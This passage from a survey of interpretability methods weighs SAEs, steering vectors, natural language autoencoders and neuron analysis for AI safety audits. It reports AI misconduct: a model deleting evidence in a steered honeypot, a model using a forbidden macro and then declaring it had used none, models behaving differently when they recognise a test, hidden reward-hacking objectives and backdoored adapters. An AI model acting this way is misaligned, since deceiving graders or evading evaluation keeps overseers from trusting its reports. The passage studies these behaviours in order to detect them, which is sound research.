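The researchers first trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare a version from early in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior, with the final version. On tests of misalignment, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety were more active in the final version. For the honeypots, the researchers measured these features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

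They then tried to suppress the awareness by steering. They used 14 vectors: ten SAE features and four contrast vectors, each of which was the difference between the activations on two short prompts. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against each vector in turn, at every token, and repeated the tests:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, worst vector |
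|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypot scenarios, every vector made the model mention testing less often, but only some led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1 to 5 per cent. The figure of about 8 per cent is therefore the highest rate from 14 attempts. It shows that the original rate of zero depended partly on something these vectors affect, but it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real.

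Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced remarks about testing less than the original steering did, and it caused no misaligned actions. The control closely matches the SAE features but not the contrast vectors, whose lengths varied.

In one honeypot, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students and can delete the evidence during a maintenance window. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete it, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered against a contrast vector for being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness the model does not express can affect its behaviour. But the steered model did not discuss the decision, whereas the unsteered model usually does when it misbehaves, so the steering may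 simply have damaged its reasoning.

Alternatively, the vectors may mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, so subtracting them would remove some of both. Anthropic considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. Anthropic also examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model without steering. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly.

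The system card does not rank SAE features against simple steering vectors, although the audit is sometimes cited as a case where the features failed to beat them. In longer simulated conversations, at least two vectors, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the contrast vector for fictional versus real scenarios, increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The contrast vector needed only two prompts, whereas the feature needed a trained SAE. The SAE also helped the researchers find that representations of fake content had grown during training, which was one of their two reasons for making evaluation awareness their main focus.

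The results were moderately reassuring. Even with the most harmful vectors, the final model was no more misaligned than Sonnet 4, which suggests that its improvement was partly genuine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, noting that the model had also improved in situations where it could not have known it was being tested. The audit meets the standard for a safety decision in that it changed how far Anthropic trusted its own tests, though nothing in the card suggests that it changed whether or when Anthropic released the model.

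Evaluation awareness remained a problem. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic chose not to report full results for one set of tests because the model so often recognised them as tests. In 2026, the auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 steered against evaluation awareness again. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditors used the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about testing and on a matched control.

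### Turning activations into words

The Sonnet 4.5 auditors had to guess which concept mattered before they could make a contrast vector for it. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that helped to trace Claude's Russian replies to faulty data remove that step, because they describe an activation in words. The half that writes the description z, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study and receives the activation in place of a word. The half that rebuilds the activation as ĥ, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's earlier layers. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual measure of success is

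fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average scores zero. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both halves on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This made the descriptions readable but, as they acknowledge, also introduced unknown biases from Opus's guesses. To check for a private code between the two halves, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most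 of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the team's colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The paper reports that an AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder, but no access to the training data, found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

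This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed more than five times in six. It also had help from earlier research, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer where others had already found a feature for flaws in reward models. NLAs from a later layer described some of the model's odd habits but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor without this knowledge would have to try several layers. When the auditor could search the data from the first stage of training, it quickly found the invented study and the NLA added nothing.

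NLAs found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 16 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's responses in a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude.ai. These figures are better for comparing tests than for measuring awareness exactly, because the NLAs described only 50 random tokens per response. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright.

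Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro (a programming shortcut) after being told not to, then added a variable declaring that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead the system grading its work, though it had not written this anywhere.

In the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers used an NLA to investigate why the model had given the correct answer to a sum, 491, without mentioning that a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's output referred to deception only at the moment the model answered, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs supported this conclusion by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present these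 findings as diagnoses and do not say that any of them delayed a release.

The greatest danger is still that an NLA will produce a convincing but false explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. But they could only check claims about the model's input text, and no one has a comparable way to check claims about its internal reasoning.

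NLAs also need far too much compute to replace probes as monitors. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so reading every activation in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a less compute-intensive way to put activations into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many texts to find out which words an activation generally makes more likely later on. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the result as the set of concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

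The lens applies one fixed matrix at each layer, so it has much less capacity than an NLA to fabricate an explanation. But it outputs only a list of words, and the user has to work out how they are related. In one of the outside commentaries Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model.

Its main technical weakness is noise. Suppose a change in an activation alters a word's score by 2, 2, 2 and −30 at four places in the training texts. The average is −6, which has the wrong sign for three of the four. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the J++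 lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

A more basic limit is that a model can use information without being ready to put it into words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an experiment in which a model appeared to use the fact that a text was in Spanish by two routes, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning. Intervening on the representations found by the lens disrupted only the second route, so an auditor who relied on the lens could miss information that still influences the model's behaviour.

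## What circuits, neurons and learned features have delivered

Critics who say bottom-up work has achieved almost nothing and defenders who list its successes often treat three kinds of research as one: strict circuit analysis, searches through the features learned by SAEs and similar networks, and studies of the model's own neurons. Only circuit analysis has to trace connections between components. A feature and a neuron's output are both directions in activation space, so a safety result that needs only a feature or a neuron is weak evidence about the value of circuits.

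### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Until 2023, researchers had found circuits mainly in small models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same methods to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. It examined how the model selects the letter that matches the correct answer on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, but not how the model determines which answer is correct.

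Small models are surprisingly bad at that step. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 32 per cent when it was judged by the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer, but only 26 per cent, about the same as guessing, when it had to choose a letter. The large version scored 65 per cent by the first method and 68 per cent by the second.

Chinchilla depends on attention heads to choose the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with each earlier position's key, and copies values mostly from the positions that score highest. Lieberum and colleagues traced 80 per cent of the positive direct effect on the correct letter to 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs. When they patched the outputs of all 45 from one question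 into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question.

The most interesting of the 45 were what the researchers called correct letter heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter beside the right answer and copy it to the output. On MMLU questions, the researchers could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encoded an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the format.

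Removing the opening sentence or replacing the line breaks made no significant difference, but when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. So the heads seem to use both the place in the list and the particular letters. When numbers replaced the letters, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The explanation describes how the model succeeds, so it can hardly be expected to cover this failure, though the result is sometimes held against it.

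Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work "very labor intensive" and their results noisy and at times contradictory. For example, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. The study demonstrated circuit analysis on a skill with no obvious bearing on safety, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were right to cite it as evidence of how slow the method was in 2023. But a later study of how a safety-trained model withholds answers started from the heads that Lieberum and colleagues had found.

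### Wrong answers under harmful framing

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer for harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what random guessing would produce. A model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would score zero.

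The researchers considered three explanations. The model might have come to treat the wrong answer as true, a late layer might have reversed its choice, or something might have stopped the attention heads from finding the right answer. To tell these apart, they used features from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers.

One feature is normally active on the correct answer. Under harmful framing it weakened, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one, so the model still seemed to recognise the truth. If the model had reversed its answer only at a late stage, the attention heads would still have attended to the correct answer. Often they did not, which left interference with attention as the remaining explanation.

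A head's score for an answer is the dot product of a query and a key. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = q · k = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the position that sends the query, bⱼ is the strength of feature j on the answer, and mᵢⱼ is a fixed number that depends on the head's weights. A positive m draws attention to the answer, and a negative m pushes it away.

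An example with made-up numbers shows how this can produce a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer gains 4 points for being correct but loses 5 because a refusal feature in the query interacts with a harm feature on the answer, for a total of −1. The wrong answer gains nothing and loses only 0.5, so it wins. Switching off the refusal feature removes both penalties, and the right answer wins by 4 to 0. The right answer also wins if the wrong answer is made to look more harmful, so that it loses 3 points instead of 0.5.

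In the real model, Goel and colleagues found a feature that is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative, which they named "refuse and redirect". Its interaction with harm-detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs, while its interaction with the correct-answer features was negligible. They then intervened:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
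| No harmful framing | 100% |
| Harmful framing | 48.1% |
| Harmful framing, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful framing, harm detection raised on the wrong answer | 81% |

Suppressing the refusal feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which supports the claim that the damage happens in attention. However, removing the harm feature from the right answer, which would fix the problem in the made-up example, did not work consistently in Claude. Goel and colleagues suggest that several features and layers may contribute to harm detection. The part of the activations that their dictionary failed to reconstruct also interacted with the refusal feature in ways they had not worked out. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results presented at a lab meeting.

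Goel and colleagues found the feature and tested the repair on the same 129 questions, so the study is still a demonstration. The repair needed only a direction, and a difference-in-means vector for refusal might have worked equally well, but they report no such comparison. They needed the circuit to find the explanation, which is that the model recognised the right answer but failed to attend to it. This matters when testing models for dangerous knowledge, because a poor score on alarming questions may reflect a refusal mechanism rather than ignorance. Outside such tests, suppressing refusal would help people who say they intend harm.

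### Attribution graphs

A study like this one examines a few heads that researchers already suspect. Attribution graphs, which trace the features behind a single output, search more broadly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces some hallucinations to misfires in a circuit that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and presents evidence that fine-tuning builds a general "harmful requests" feature out of more specific ones. A steering vector for refusal would reveal neither. However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only part of the computation. The original graphs also didn't show why heads attended where they did. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for this in its *Transformer Circuits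 Thread*, along with a warning that transcoders, the sparse networks that stand in for MLPs in such graphs, can misrepresent how a model computes its output. The graphs have nonetheless contributed to a real audit, where they supported Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' diagnosis of Claude Opus 4.6's answer to the rigged sum. This is the closest that circuit analysis in the strict sense has come to informing a safety decision.

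### A hidden objective

In March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* put learned features to a harder test. Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

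The audit was blind, but it compared teams with different kinds of access and did not isolate the effect of SAEs. The successful teams could read both the activations and the training data, which included documents describing the flaws.

The later tests of NLAs, on a model with the same kind of objective, suggest that access to the data mattered more. An AI auditor that could search the data didn't need an NLA, and one without the data rarely succeeded with other interpretability tools. Skilled people might have got more out of the same SAEs. Still, the 2025 audit is best counted as a successful demonstration of auditing with full access, not as a tested gain for SAEs. The audit didn't require a circuit either, because the teams had to find out what the model was trying to do, not how it computed each answer.

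### Persona features

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment makes a better case for learned features. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) investigates why such narrow training had such broad effects.

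They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They then ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and computed for each feature

change = (average strength after) − (average strength before)

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most. They kept the ten that most strongly made the model misbehave while leaving at least 90 per cent of its answers coherent. Testing features one at a time is slow, and Goel, Kauvar and Turner have since found that a feature's connections to later parts of a model can help predict whether steering with it will work (*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, 2026).

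The strongest of the ten features was most active on text by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. The researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. These findings suggest that the fine-tuned models misbehave because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its first stage of training, and rewarding bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

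The most practical result is a possible early warning sign of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise sound training data. Misalignment appeared on their tests when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature's activation rose clearly at 5 per cent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and also scored zero.

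That is a tested improvement over a standard behavioural evaluation, though the tests used artificial models and related kinds of data. The signal at 5 per cent would be an early warning to a developer looking for contaminated data, but it might be a false alarm to one asking whether this particular model is dangerous, unless later tests uncovered behaviour that the 44 prompts had missed. An ordinary check of the training data might also have found the bad advice, without access to activations.

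Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could grade it automatically and were looking for the effects of a short period of fine-tuning. When they ranked features using the fine-tuning data but not the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. That is encouraging for audits where the misbehaviour isn't known in advance, although someone would still have to read through the list. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the problem, and this fix did not use SAEs.

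*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with single features produced misalignment in up to 62 per cent of responses from normal models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the personas come from ordinary human writing, and it identifies data that a developer could try removing.

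None of this needed a circuit, and it may not have needed an SAE. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction, and it extracts a persona representation before any misaligned model exists. Anthropic's persona vectors, which are derived from a written description of a trait, also predicted such shifts in personality. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler RepE methods did, but they are describing their experience, not a measured comparison. Their claim is plausible because the SAE led them to suspect that a persona was involved, and researchers need that hypothesis before they can compute a difference-in-means direction. They also noted that understanding how the features interact might still require work on circuits.

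### Single neurons

Most researchers gave up on single neurons for the reasons that led to SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, argue that earlier work paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what the neuron then does. An MLP neuron with activation a changes the residual stream from h to

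h + av

where v is a fixed column of the model's weights. This is the steering formula, except that the model sets the strength itself.

In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one neuron is active both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read such effects and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

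*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety. Their practical advantage over SAEs, probes and steering vectors is that they require no training or labelling. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick out neurons that seemed relevant. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Probes are therefore still the better choice for detection when labels are available, but neurons could be a starting point for a new kind of harm that has no labelled examples yet.

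The auditing results are stronger. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the details. Shone and Dunlap collected 68 LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Ten were clean, and 58 had hidden behaviours such as false beliefs, tricks for earning reward or a secret word that the model would hint at but never admit to. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model without knowing how anyone had trained it. It examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each set of tools:

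| What the auditor could use | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 40% |
| Output, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Output and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One of the models would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The method works because fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons that already had roles, so a change in a neuron whose role is known is a clue to what the model has learned.

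A blind audit measured this gain, and it added tools in steps, which addresses one of the complaints about the 2025 audit. Steering along the main direction of change accounted for 21 of the 35 points, so directions contributed more than neurons. The percentages cover only altered models, so they don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag an unaltered one. Opus 5.5 also judged the verdicts, with access to the training descriptions, so it may have been lenient towards reasoning like its own.

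These audits did not depend on circuits, since they did not require tracing connections between neurons. Some researchers have recently even used RepE to find the neurons. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) takes the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, projects it onto a refusal direction, and labels the neurons with large positive scores as safety neurons. The method analyzes neurons, as bottom-up work does, but uses the refusal direction to define safety.

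### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Shone and Dunlap's other case study concerns unlearning, one of the results that Hendrycks and Hiscott credit to RepE. They tested 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 questions. In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the models scored close to 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. But according to 新智元, when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning.

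This finding relies on the difference between storing an answer and choosing its letter, which Lieberum and colleagues had already seen in the smaller Chinchilla model. It did not require analysing neurons or directions. Any developer can run the check in an afternoon, and anyone who relies on unlearning before publishing a model's weights has good reason to do so. Passing the check would not prove that the knowledge is gone, so the other nine models may also retain some of it.

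Examining the neurons helped explain what had happened to the knowledge. Some unlearning methods, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, had in effect planted a trigger that scrambled the model's internal computation when it processed text about cybersecurity. RMU's random target encourages much the same scrambling. Other methods let the model compute the answer and then suppressed it in the last layers by amplifying neurons that are active on all kinds of text, by a factor of 3 to 50, or of hundreds in one case.

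Interventions supported this account. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

Researchers had long suspected that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, and accuracy on other, unrelated facts returned to 88 per cent of its original level. The attack showed that the knowledge was recoverable, but not what had been hiding it. The neuron study identified those mechanisms, so developers can look for them in new unlearning methods.

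## Direct comparisons on the same tasks

Separate studies of RepE and SAEs are hard to compare because their models, concepts and scoring rules differ. Three studies from early 2025 ran both kinds of method on the same tasks, and SAEs performed worse in all three. Other researchers have since disputed one of the results.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to test methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. They tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open Google models from 2024, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with short labels written by language models, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. Most of the other methods learned each concept from up to 144 examples, which cost less than a cent to generate.

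Some passages in the detection test were deliberately difficult because they used a word related to the concept in a different sense. If the concept were rivers, for example, a passage might be about a savings bank.

For steering, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it related to the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

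score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from their own run of the benchmark. When asked for the French for "good evening", a model with an "alcohol" feature turned up answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5, losing a point only for fluency. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the question.

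Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method. For each concept, they chose the best strength on five instructions and reported the score on five others. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to mention the concept. They also introduced a new method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to do both tasks. The table gives averages over the four layers:

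| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

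Prompting steered better than any method from either tradition. Its score also rose most with model size, from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to almost 1.1 on Gemma-2-9B, while the scores for ReFT-r1, difference-in-means and SAEs rose only slightly or fell. If that pattern held, prompting would have an even larger lead on current models, but two small models are not enough to establish a trend.

The results for RepE were mixed. Difference-in-means beat SAEs on average, but only narrowly at the later layer of Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 0.158 to the SAE's 0.140. LAT, the method from the original RepE paper, steered worse than SAEs. Wu and colleagues paired LAT's examples at random. Matched pairs, which Zou and colleagues often used, might have worked better.

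The gap between LAT and SAEs may not mean much, because both scored about as low as a model with no steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores of 0.16 to 0.17 for three unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts. Unsteered models can score above zero because an ordinary answer sometimes includes the concept by chance. The concepts and models differed from those in the original benchmark, so these scores are only a rough estimate of what an unsteered model would score there.

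The SAEs' main problem in detection was that choosing features by their labels often gave the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature instead, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using Gemma's activations, so the test did not require much understanding of the model.

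Good detection did not lead to good steering. Choosing SAE features using the examples did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than LAT. Zou and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023.

AxBench also rewards a model for working a topic into its answer, which is rather different from what a safety team usually wants. An instruction-tuned model will do this if asked, but a prompt is less useful when the model can't be trusted to follow it or when the aim is to suppress something without mentioning it. For example, Anthropic's auditors used both SAE features and contrast vectors to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests.

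### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. Neuronpedia's labels mostly describe the text that activates a feature, but a feature that detects a concept may have little influence on what the model writes. In one example, a feature that was active on the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. A "hair" feature from a later layer produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

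They proposed an output score to identify features like the second one. They first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector most directly promotes. They then steer with the feature while the model continues a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. If r is its rank among the model's predictions, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, then

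output score = (1 − r/V)p with steering − (1 − r/V)p without steering

The calculation takes about six seconds per feature and requires no examples of the concept. Features in the early layers mostly scored near zero, and high scores were more common in later layers.

The table compares steering scores on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
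| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it was present before they applied the filter. The filter raised their unfiltered scores by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31.

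The unfiltered scores were probably higher because the benchmark was run differently. New instructions were sampled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge, and each rating was averaged over five answers before the harmonic mean was taken. Averaging first is more lenient. If one answer is rated 2, 0 and 2 and another 0, 2 and 2, both score zero under the original rule, which takes the harmonic mean for each answer separately. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. The figures therefore do not show that SAEs overtook ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

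The filter also removes concepts from the test. ReFT-r1 was scored on all 500 concepts at each layer, while the filtered SAE score covers only the concepts whose features passed. The output score helps identify features that will not work, but it does not provide a better feature for the same concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each SAE feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the feature was active, and looked for a tag that this share predicted well. They discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

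On several forums, the relabelled features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench. They still did worse than prompting overall. The gap had mostly closed on the concept rating, so the remainder came largely from answers that were less fluent or strayed from the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

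Their comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts, and nobody retrained LoRA on the new ones. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old, perhaps because the topics were simpler, so LoRA might have improved as well. Keeping the best matches also favours topics that the SAE represents clearly. Wu and colleagues had already chosen features by how well they detected a concept, and steering did not improve, which suggests that the easier concepts account for a good part of the improvement.

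One control supports the view that labels matter. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were broadly in line with AxBench's. The language model judge also made mistakes. After they turned up a "Spain" feature, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge scored the output zero on whether it included the concept.

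Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept in AxBench, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for every feature, so this cannot explain the better scores. Jørgensen and Hansen wrongly write that AxBench used the same strength for all features. They also report that they did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

Choosing which features to steer with remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering towards it. Features with directions similar to that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so adding some of them to the set could help.

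Sparse features can also compete when researchers optimise them for the task. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered models towards different levels of thinking, such as understanding or evaluating, and scored the answers using AxBench's rule. Its method came first on five of six levels. On "understand", it scored 0.950, against 0.752 for contrastive activation addition, a form of difference-in-means. But the same kind of optimisation without sparse features scored 0.907, so most of that gain came from the optimisation.

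### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test with a clearer use in safety. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to help most on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training set than one that uses the whole activation.

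The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some prompts and made others innocuous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous tasks that were not used in training.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts. They were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

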